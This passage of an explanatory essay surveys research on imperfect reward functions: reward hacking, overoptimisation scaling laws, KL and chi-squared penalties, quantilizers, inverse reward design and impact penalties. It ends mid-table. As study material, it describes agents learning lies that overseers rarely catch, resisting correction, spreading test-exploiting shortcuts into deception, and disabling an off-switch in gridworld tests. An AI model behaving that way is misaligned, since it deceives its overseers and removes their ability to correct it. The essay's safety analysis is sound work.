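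Designers could stop correcting the value function early, before it fits the reward errors. Byrnes thinks this could help, but he thinks stopping all such learning at a fixed time would be too crude. The agent's goals would then depend on accidents of its early training, and it would have to extend half-formed concepts to situations it has never met. He calls this problem under-sculpting and says he has no elegant solution.

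Byrnes is particularly worried about reward functions that depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and its results, which he calls "behaviorist". Under such a function, a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose an agent gains 1 point from each successful lie and loses 5 points when its overseers catch it. If they catch 30% of its lies, it loses an average of 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 points per lie and learns to be honest. But if it learns to recognise situations in which they catch only 5%, it gains an average of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.7 points per lie there, and training will reinforce lying in those situations. A larger penalty lowers the detection rate below which lying gains points on average, but it can't deter any kind of lie that the overseers never catch.

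In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes responds to David Silver and Richard Sutton's suggestion that future agents could learn mainly from experience, with rewards taken from measurable facts such as heart rates or exam results. A neural network would combine these measurements to suit the user's goal, and the user's feedback would correct the network over time. Byrnes accepts that powerful AI systems may learn this way but does not accept that the feedback would keep them safe. If the goal is to improve the user's fitness and the reward depends on a step counter, the agent could attach the counter to a machine that shakes it. The user would object and the designers would fix the reward, which usually works today when an agent misbehaves.

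Byrnes expects this cycle to fail once an agent can foresee the correction. The agent may then hide what it is doing or prevent anyone from changing it, and for some plans, feedback after the event comes too late. He compares such an agent to a person whose present values lead them to avoid an addictive drug, even though their brain's reward system would favour it after one dose. Some people with an addiction take medicines that block a drug's rewarding effects, which in effect edits their own reward function. People usually approve of this, but a designer would not want an agent to protect mistaken goals in the same way.

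Byrnes and Turner disagree partly about how to explain the same evidence, which is that people are not ruthless maximisers of reward. Turner attributes this to the way learning turns rewards into many separate values, while Byrnes attributes it largely to an unusual reward function, in which social drives respond to a person's thoughts as well as their actions. For example, someone can feel proud of an act that nobody else knows about. If Byrnes is right, designers who reward only visible results have left out the part of the human reward function that makes people kind.

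They also differ on what a mixture of goals would achieve. Turner expects AI systems to learn many values by default, and thinks people could do well if the system cares about them strongly enough, even if it also cares about paperclips. He thinks it is easier to instil some concern for people than to make that the system's only concern. Byrnes would reply that variety alone does not help, because an agent that wants paperclips, staples and folders is no kinder than one that wants only paperclips.

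Byrnes limits his argument to agents that learn mostly by reinforcement. In his reply to Silver and Sutton, he notes that pretraining makes a language model imitate human text directly, without any reward. He therefore treats the apparent kindness of current chatbots as some evidence that they are not pretending, and expects that evidence to weaken as more of their abilities come from reinforcement learning.

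### The best reward for a limited learner

Even designers who know the true reward function exactly may do better to train an agent with a different one. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg studied this as the *optimal reward problem*. They separated the reward by which the designer judges the results from the reward that the agent receives, and asked which choice of the second gives the best results by the first:

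r* = the r that maximises E[true return | the agent learns from r]

No reward is better than the true reward for an agent that optimises perfectly. But real agents have limited foresight, memory and training time, and a different reward can make up for these limits.

Suppose a robot that looks after a cupboard plans only one day ahead. Under the true reward, it compares −1 for emptying the cupboard with 0 for leaving it alone, so it never starts. If the owners instead give it 1 point for a covered floor, it empties the cupboard. The next day it compares 20 points for putting everything back with 1 point for leaving the floor covered, so it puts everything back. It now earns about 0.37 true points per day instead of 0.

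The same proxy made a far-sighted robot leave everything on the floor forever. It is a good reward for the weaker robot but the worst possible one for the stronger robot, so owners who upgrade without changing the reward will get a much worse result.

Reward shaping avoids this. The owners can keep the true reward but add 2 points when the robot empties the cupboard and subtract 2 when it puts everything back. The robot that looks one day ahead gains 1 point by starting, and the next day it prefers 18 points for finishing to −1 for leaving the floor covered. For the far-sighted robot, the added points cancel over each cycle, so it also finishes the job. But the owners have to know which steps lead towards the goal.

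### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found a similar result for language models. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of pairs of answers that it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues measure this by *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the answers that the language model is currently likely to give:

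variance = ½ × E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

where y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the model.

Suppose a language model gives a good answer half the time and a mediocre one otherwise, and almost never gives a terrible one. Two reward models score these answers as follows:

| Reward model | Good | Mediocre | Terrible | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.49 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.0001 |
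| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |

Reward model A is perfectly accurate, but it hardly distinguishes the two answers that the language model gives. Their rewards differ by 0.02 under A and by 1 under reward model B, so with A the policy gradient is about fifty times smaller and learning takes about fifty times as long. B misjudges terrible answers, but this makes almost no difference because the language model almost never writes one.

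Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the average reward variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes it ten times larger. It applies to both the true reward and the proxy. They also prove, for a simplified language model with a separate parameter for each answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate reward model gives a high score to a single good answer and much lower scores to all others. Training with it takes time at most proportional to 1 divided by the initial probability of that answer.

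Their experiments used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a strong existing reward model stood in for human judgement as the "ground truth". They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers, some from the language model itself and some from a public data set. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between ground-truth scores without changing the ranking. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they obtained these figures (three of the five mixtures are shown):

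| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the public data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on the public data set | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken differences | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

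The perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken differences between rewards raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with a learned proxy worked better than training directly on the ground truth. After one pass, the increase in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because Razin and colleagues had included a perfectly accurate model that they deliberately weakened. These correlations were calculated from only a handful of reward models.

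In another test, several language models were each trained with four public reward models, and the reward model that worked best differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in the ground-truth reward.

These results concern the speed of learning and do not show that an inaccurate reward is a better goal. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer with a proxy, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accuracy also matters more when a system searches directly for high scores. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the answers affects which one is picked, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

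### Training on wrong answers

Developers train many recent models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program called a *verifier* checks the model's results on tasks such as mathematics problems with known answers. Both the verifier and the answer key can be wrong, so these tasks are convenient for testing how much error training can tolerate.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the errors by two rates. The false-positive rate, f₊, is the share of wrong answers that get a reward, and the false-negative rate, f₋, is the share of right answers that don't. If these errors are independent of everything else about an answer, its expected reward is

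f₊ + (1 − f₊ − f₋) × true reward

where the true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With both rates at 30%, right answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong answers 0.3. The best policy is the same as before, but the difference between right and wrong answers has shrunk to 0.4. A learner has to average over roughly six times as many answers to see it equally clearly, because (1/0.4)² = 6.25. If the two rates add up to 100%, the reward contains no information, and beyond that it favours wrong answers.

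This kind of noise should therefore slow learning without changing what the model eventually learns. The experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which cover several kinds of noise and several model families, agree with this prediction. But the paper also notes that language models used as verifiers make a different kind of error. Their verdicts can depend on the order of the answers or the wording of their instructions, so their errors are neither uniform nor independent.

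Errors that depend on a feature of the answer can do much more damage than random ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and 50% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones are right. A verifier judges every short answer correctly but accepts 40% of the wrong long ones, so it is wrong about only 12% of all answers. Short answers receive an average reward of 0.5, while long ones receive 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. Training will lead the model to write long answers, and its accuracy will fall from 45% to 40% as its reward rises. Errors on a random 30% of answers would not have this effect.

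Mistakes in an answer key are different again, because they stay the same each time the model sees the problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested this by replacing some correct answers in the key with the wrong answer that the model itself gave most often. In most of the seven combinations of model and subject, replacing up to 30% of the answers left test performance close to what correct answers gave. Above that, the results varied:

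| Model and subject | Effect of wrong answers in the key |
|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics and science | tolerated up to 70% |
| Qwen, problems about graphs | worse at 50% |
| Llama | worse at 50% |

Qwen and Llama are families of language models from Alibaba and Meta. Llama learned to match the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones, which suggests it was memorising the answer key rather than learning to reason. In general, the combinations whose training reward levelled off sooner were less robust. The same paper also tested rewards that need no answer key. Training collapsed when a model was rewarded for being confident. Rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers made the reward rise sharply, but performance then fell.

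*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues the opposite. It treats verifier errors as engineering problems that developers can often fix, and wrong answer keys as a more lasting problem. It also stresses that real errors are often systematic and ambiguous rather than random. This point is compatible with the evidence that training can tolerate reward errors, because systematic errors can do more damage than independent ones.

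### Training on random rewards

Some models have improved even when the reward contained no useful information. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that the Qwen2.5-Math models made large gains on standard mathematics tests after training with rewards that were random, depended only on the answer's format, or favoured incorrect answers.

Many such experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used it with a random reward, which gave each answer 1 or 0 with equal probability, and with an inverted reward, which gave 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones. Under the random reward, right and wrong answers score the same on average, so any improvement must come from something other than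 the reward.

One possible explanation for the higher scores is that the models had already seen some of the test problems, as both *Reasoning or Memorization?* and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* suggest. The extra training would then make a model retrieve stored answers instead of working them out, raising its score without improving its reasoning.

How researchers measure a model's performance before training also matters. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to the format of its instructions. If the verifier looks for a boxed final answer but the instructions don't ask for one, the model can lose marks on problems it has solved. Training that only teaches it to box its answers would then appear to improve its mathematics.

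The same paper examines *clipping*, a standard rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. It finds that with random rewards, clipped training mainly changes the model's entropy, which is how widely it spreads probability over different answers. A model that concentrates probability on its most likely answers will do better where those are right and worse where they are wrong. For instance, if it gives the right answer 60% of the time and two wrong ones 20% each, squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 100% raises the right answer to 82%. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and two wrong ones 50% and 20%, the same change lowers the right answer to 24%.

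*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the result depends on the model being trained. Two versions of the language model OLMo-2, one saved during pretraining and the other during a later stage called mid-training, learned from the same recorded answers with the same random rewards but ended up with different results. Because the answers were the same, the difference can't be due to a stronger model having more correct answers among those that happened to be rewarded. Training on prompts of random text, with nothing to indicate a task, produced little improvement.

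These experiments are weak evidence that training tolerates errors in the reward, because where a random reward works as well as a correct one, the model probably learned little from the reward. They do support Turner's view that a reward function need not resemble what a model learns from it. They also make his alternative look harder, because designers can't predict the result of training from the reward alone and have to understand what the model already contains.

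### From one exploit to wider misbehaviour

A harmful lesson can also spread beyond the situations where the reward was wrong. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, review evidence that models which learn apparently harmless shortcuts can go on to deceive people, hide their intentions and cooperate only when it suits them, and that this behaviour can survive later safety training. They suggest that the model learns a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task and looking for whatever is easiest to satisfy.

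Their explanation is that a reward reduces the many features people care about in an answer to one number, so a valid proof and an invented one that reaches the right result can get the same score. Which of them training reinforces depends on how often each succeeds. If honest work passes the tests 30% of the time and a shortcut passes 95% of the time, training will favor the shortcut once the model has found it. The shortcut would have no such advantage if honest work already passed 95% of the time. The danger is greatest on tasks that are too hard for the model to do honestly.

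Wang, Tian and colleagues call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimising a compressed reward, but their explanation does not show that it is inevitable. Leaving information out of a reward does no harm if the model never finds a way to exploit the gap, or if the best-scoring behaviour is also what people want. The evidence that shortcuts can spread matters more to the case for using an approximate reward, which assumes that training can produce a well-behaved agent from an inexact reward. If a few exploitable tests can teach a model to deceive people in unrelated tasks, designers cannot judge a reward error only by the harm it does in the tasks where it occurs.

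Developers may be able to change what a model learns from a flawed reward without correcting the reward. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, then leave out that instruction when people use the model. Exploiting the tests earns the same reward as before, but it no longer requires disobedience, so training should reinforce disobedience less. In *recontextualisation*, the model writes its answers under an instruction not to exploit the tests, and developers then train it on those answers with the instruction replaced by one that allows it. The aim is for the model to behave well even when its instructions would let it behave badly.

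Both methods follow from the idea that a reward strengthens whatever led the model to act, and that this depends on how the model understood its instructions. Neither method corrects the faulty reward. A model trained by inoculation may still exploit a test when an instruction seems to permit it, so its developers have to consider what instructions other people might give it.

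## Getting good behaviour from an approximate reward

Designers who accept that their reward function is wrong can limit how hard an agent optimises it. They can also have the agent treat the function as evidence about what they want, or penalise the agent for changes that would be hard to undo. All these methods make the agent perform worse than it otherwise would if the reward function turns out to have been right.

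### Staying close to a trusted policy

Suppose the owners already have a robot that imitates the way they tidy up. It isn't very useful, but they trust it. Write π₀ for its policy. Instead of looking for the highest proxy return, a new robot could choose the policy π that maximises

λ × (expected proxy return of π) − KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far π departs from the trusted policy, and λ sets the optimisation pressure. The new robot copies the old one at λ = 0 and approaches a pure maximiser as λ grows. Developers often use this kind of penalty when training language models by reinforcement learning, with the pretrained model as π₀.

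The solution multiplies the probability of each plan under π₀ by exp(λ × proxy return) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the old robot ignores the toys on 89.9% of days, puts them away on 10% and hides them under the sofa on 0.1%. In the first section, putting the toys away earned 7.29 points under both the camera's reward and the true one, while hiding them earned 9 under the camera's reward and nothing under the true one. If ignoring the toys earns nothing under either, the new robot behaves as follows:

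| λ | Puts toys away | Hides toys | Proxy return | True return | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 2% | 6.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 94% | 5% | 7.3 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 77% | 23% | 7.7 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 37% | 63% | 8.4 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2% | 98% | 9.0 | 0.1 | 6.7 |

KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The proxy return rises from each row to the next, but the true return peaks just below λ = 1 and then falls to almost nothing. The owners can measure only the proxy return, so they can't tell where to stop.

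Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: a useful level of pressure exists even for a very poor proxy. Their trusted policy is a random choice among the best uninformed policies, whose expected true reward is V₀. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy that carries at most that much information about the true reward, and a λ above 0 at which the agent does better than V₀ on average. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others, since otherwise the agent would gain nothing by choosing between them.

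The proof uses a proxy equal to η × true reward + random noise, where η is small enough to meet the limit on bits. When λ is close to 0, the noise favours worse policies as often as better ones, so its effect averages out, leaving an improvement of η × (variance of the true reward among the policies) per unit of λ. If two equally likely policies have true rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01, and with η = 0.01 a λ of 0.1 gains about 0.00001.

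The theorem gives no method for finding a suitable λ, and the gain it guarantees may be tiny. It also assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to the true reward, but errors in learned reward functions are often systematic. For example, annotators may reward progress on a task as if the task were finished.

### How true reward rises and falls

To measure the effect of growing pressure, researchers need a true reward they can compute. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against the proxies, and recorded the gold score as the models moved away from their starting point. The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed the formula

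gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of data behind it. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times as far. Whatever the constants, the formula therefore implies that the whole gain is gone once the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

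At a given distance from the starting policy, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. In these tests, the penalty therefore gave no more true benefit than training without it and stopping at the same distance. Larger language models reached their peak gold score at about the same distance as smaller ones.

Some later methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same problem occurs with these methods and follows the same formula, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

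More recent work asks how far a given amount of data allows an agent to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with a KL limit of K nats and M comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Even a perfect judge could only pick the best of these, and the best of n normally distributed values is at most about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average.

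When pM is 1,000, the data support a gain of at most 3.9σ, and raising the KL limit above 7.6 nats cannot increase this maximum. When pM is a million, the maximum is 5.4σ and the corresponding KL limit is 14.5 nats. A thousand times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL limit with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a slower increase wastes some of the data and a faster one risks overoptimisation.

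They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly in proportion to √(log M). This formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained about half. For the smallest proxy, however, plain log M fitted about equally well.

Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to find each peak, so their curve shows what designers could achieve if they knew exactly where to stop. They selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training a new policy, and no people took part.

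### A rule for stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop training that does not require measuring the true return during training. As in the proof about hackable proxies, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Training first moves the policy in the direction of the proxy. When the policy reaches the edge of what is possible in the environment, it can only move along that edge, and moving in this new direction may lower the true return.

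Suppose the designers know that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. If the policy currently moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the angle between its movement and the true reward's direction can be as large as φ + θ. The true return can fall only if this exceeds 90°. The designers should therefore stop when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy vector)

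The right-hand side is sin θ times the fastest rate at which the proxy return can rise. With θ = 30°, they stop as soon as the proxy return rises at less than half that rate.

This rule can handle the earlier example of one bad state among a million. The true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the proxy matches them except that it gives 1 to a state worth 0. The angle between the two functions is only about 0.2°. If the agent starts by visiting all states equally often and can shift its visits freely, a rough calculation shows that the rule stops it while it still divides its time among the best 25,000 or so states. It spends less than a thousandth of its time in the bad state and loses about 1 point out of 90, whereas an agent that fully maximised the proxy would lose nearly all 90.

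If θ is an upper bound on the angle, the rule guarantees that the true return never falls during training. If the designers underestimate the angle, the agent may in the worst case do as much harm as it would without the rule. The designers might estimate θ by asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour, but this requires a reliable source of true reward, which may be expensive.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in many small random environments with random reward functions. Without the rule, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the roughly 80% of experiments with no fall, stopping early could only lose reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule when avoiding a fall is essential.

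### When a KL penalty is not enough

A KL penalty can fail if the proxy reward sometimes has enormous errors. Suppose that under the trusted policy the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x², so an error above a million occurs once in a trillion tries. An agent that produces such an error once in a thousand tries, and otherwise copies the trusted policy, raises its average proxy reward by at least 1,000, but its KL divergence from the trusted policy is only about 0.02 nats. Its true reward can barely improve, because its behaviour is unchanged on 999 tries out of 1,000.

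This trick is useless when errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. An error that occurs once in a trillion tries is only about 7, so producing it once in a thousand tries raises the average by less than 0.01.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the result of optimising a proxy reward with a KL penalty depends on the distribution of the proxy's errors. If the errors have light tails, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true reward. If they have heavy tails, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true reward than the trusted policy. Kwa and colleagues measured reward models whose errors appeared to be light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in real-world data.

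Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a known positive correlation r under the trusted policy, and they say an agent hacks the proxy if it gets less true reward than that policy. Their penalty uses the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²), which averages the squared ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the trusted policy's and subtracts 1. In the heavy-tailed example, χ² is about a million, while the KL divergence is 0.02.

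We can see why this works by splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an uncorrelated error. In units of the proxy's standard deviation, the error part has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A change of policy with divergence χ² can raise its average by at most √χ² times that amount. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under the trusted policy, it follows that

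true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the same proxy gain doesn't guarantee any true gain. The penalty should be stronger when the correlation is weaker. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, the penalty's strength should be √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward.

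Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often the two policies visit each state, not just which actions they choose. A robot that takes one different turn at a fork has changed its actions only slightly, but it may spend the rest of the day in another room. They tested environments where earlier researchers had found reward hacking, and in every one, penalizing differences in state visits gave more true reward than penalizing differences in actions. Chi-squared penalties were often better than KL penalties and less sensitive to the chosen strength.

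With this method, designers need to measure the correlation only on behaviour they already know and can judge. But the standard deviations must be finite, which rules out the heavy-tailed example above. The method also restricts the agent to states that the trusted policy reaches, because visiting any other state makes the divergence infinite. The agent therefore cannot invent the new strategies that were Skalse's reason for using reward functions.

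### Choosing at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor proposed a simpler limit in 2016. A *quantilizer* considers the actions a trusted policy might take and ranks them by proxy reward. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by how likely the trusted policy is to take it.

This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before. If actions have a hidden cost that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times its value under the trusted policy. For example, if q = 0.01 and the trusted policy's expected cost is 0.001, the new expected cost is at most 0.1. The bound holds however wrong the proxy is, even if every costly action is in the top 1%.

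A KL limit gives much weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q = 13.5% has a KL divergence of 2 nats from the trusted policy, and can raise the chance of a 0.1% action to at most 0.74%. Another policy with the same KL divergence could take that action 39% of the time. Best-of-N sampling is closer to a quantilizer in this respect, because it makes no answer more than N times as likely as under the trusted policy.

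A quantilizer is limited to plans that the trusted policy sometimes chooses. If that policy finds an excellent plan once in a million tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in 10,000. The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted policy is, since a hundredfold increase in an already serious risk may be unacceptable. Designers also have to apply the method to whole plans rather than to each choice, because if an agent makes ten choices in a row, each from the top half, a harmful sequence can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely.

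### Treating the reward as evidence

The methods so far take the proxy as given and limit its influence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target while keeping to dirt paths and off the grass. Her test maps contain no lava, so she doesn't consider it, and her reward function gives it an arbitrary value. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive into it.

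Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good results in the environments they have in mind. In symbols, the probability that Alice writes a particular proxy is proportional to

exp(β × expected true return of the behaviour it produces on her test maps)

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the proxy to the possible true reward functions. Since the test maps have no lava, the true value of lava makes no difference to how well any proxy does there. The robot therefore learns that Alice prefers dirt to grass but learns nothing about lava.

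Suppose the target is worth 10 points, each step costs 1, and the robot considers three values for a square of lava equally likely. A straight route takes five steps and crosses one such square, while a detour takes eight steps and avoids it:

| Value of the lava square | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5 | 2 |
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 15 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 2 |
| Worst case | −5 | 2 |

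A robot that is uncertain about its reward function still drives through the lava if it maximises the average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which is the detour.

The same method can prevent some reward hacking. In another test, two sensors always gave matching readings on Alice's maps, so her reward function could rely on either. On the new maps, some squares registered as the target on only one sensor. A robot that took the reward literally went to those squares, while one that used inverse reward design went to a target that registered on both.

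In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square and had no feature for lava. It still mostly avoided lava when Alice based her reward directly on these numbers. It did less well when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The method also requires that the reward functions the robot initially considers possible include one close to the true one. All the experiments used simple maps, with rewards that were weighted sums of features.

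This caution makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. It would take the detour even if the unknown square held a pot of gold, because its calculation would be the same. Asking Alice can prevent this. If the robot loses 1 point for asking and she answers correctly, it can take the better route in each case and earn an average of (2 + 5 + 15)/3 − 1, or about 6.3 points, instead of 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be key to dealing with mistaken objectives.

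A robot could save Alice's time by asking only when the answer would change what it does. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping condition to decide when to ask, so that an agent collects more information about the reward when further optimisation becomes risky. However, the agent may have a reason to choose questions whose answers suit it, like the child who asked the mother about careers.

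Other methods reduce the reward wherever it seems unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) trains several networks to estimate the value of each action, and gives less weight to a reward when the networks disagree or when human ratings vary. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in small grids, but the ratings came from simulated annotators. The method assumes that disagreement is high wherever the reward is badly wrong, but this isn't true when everyone makes the same mistake. If all annotators approve of a robot that has emptied a cupboard onto the floor, there is no disagreement from which the agent could tell that it shouldn't leave the mess there.

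### Preserving options

Designers can correct a reward function after seeing what it leads to, unless the agent has already done something irreversible. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a way to keep correction possible, called *attainable utility preservation*. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty for changing how well it could pursue other goals. These goals come from a set of auxiliary reward functions. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn under auxiliary function i after taking action a in state s, the new reward is

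r(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

Suppose a robot gets 1 point for reaching a goal, and a crate is in the way. If the robot does nothing, its attainable rewards under the auxiliary functions add up to 50. Pushing the crate into a corner, where it will be stuck forever, changes them by 20 in total, while walking around it changes them by 2. With λ = 0.67, the robot earns 1 − 0.67 × 20/50 = 0.73 by pushing the crate and 0.97 by walking around it.

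The auxiliary functions did not have to resemble what the designers wanted. Turner and colleagues generated each one by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1, and five were enough to protect the crate. They attribute this to overlapping abilities. A stuck crate cuts the robot off from many states, which affects how much reward it can earn under nearly any reward function, probably including the correct one.

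They compared several agents on five small grids. A standard agent maximised the reward alone. The two versions of the new method differed in whether the agent used a model to predict the later effects of its actions:

| Behaviour to avoid | Standard agent | Penalty without a model | Penalty with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | failed | passed | passed |
| Bumping into a person | failed | passed | passed |
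| Disabling its off-switch | failed | failed | passed |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back in danger | passed | passed | passed |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | passed | passed | passed |

The off-switch test shows why the penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that escapes being switched off can earn more under almost every reward function. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage this, and an agent with such a penalty disabled the switch. The version without a model failed because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch. For an auxiliary function worth 1 point per step, this comparison gives a difference of 1 point instead of the 250 points the agent would lose by being switched off.

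Designers can choose the penalty weight λ without knowing the true reward. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and removed all its other opportunities. Designers can therefore start with a high value and lower it until the agent begins to do useful work. However, they need a safe "do nothing" action, which a self-driving car on a motorway may not have. The penalty also discourages large changes that people want, such as rebuilding a kitchen.

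Attainable utility preservation does not improve the agent's goal. A robot that hides toys under the sofa can easily fetch them again, so it would receive only a small penalty and might keep hiding them. But the toys would still be intact when the owners found them, and the robot would have no strong reason to resist a new reward function.

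## When further search is worth its cost

Designers with an imperfect reward function have three options. They can keep improving it, let an agent optimise it as it is, or use a method that doesn't need an exact one, such as imitating people or choosing at random from the better plans of a trusted policy. We can write the case for improving it further as

net benefit of search = expected loss before − expected loss after − effort − cost of delay

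The expected loss afterwards includes any risk that the search itself adds.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a reward function has a uniform error of ε = 0.02. By the earlier bound, an agent that maximises it loses at most 2ε, or 4% of the largest possible return. Suppose also that each round of search halves ε, but takes effort and delay that are as bad as losing 1% of that return. If we treat the bound as the actual loss, the first round reduces the loss from 4% to 2%, for a net gain of 1%. The second reduces it to 1% and breaks even. A third would reduce it to 0.5%, for a net loss of 0.5%.

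Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the function contains a localised error that would destroy all the value if the agent found it, and a 20% chance that the agent finds such an error if it exists. The risk of disaster is 10% × 20% = 2%, an expected loss of 2 points. A round of search halves the chance that the error remains, to 5%. If the agent's chance of finding it stays at 20%, the risk falls to 1%. But if people see the function's better test score and let the agent optimise harder, raising its chance of finding the error to 50%, the risk becomes 5% × 50% = 2.5%, higher than before the search.

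| Points lost | No search | One round, same optimisation | One round, harder optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
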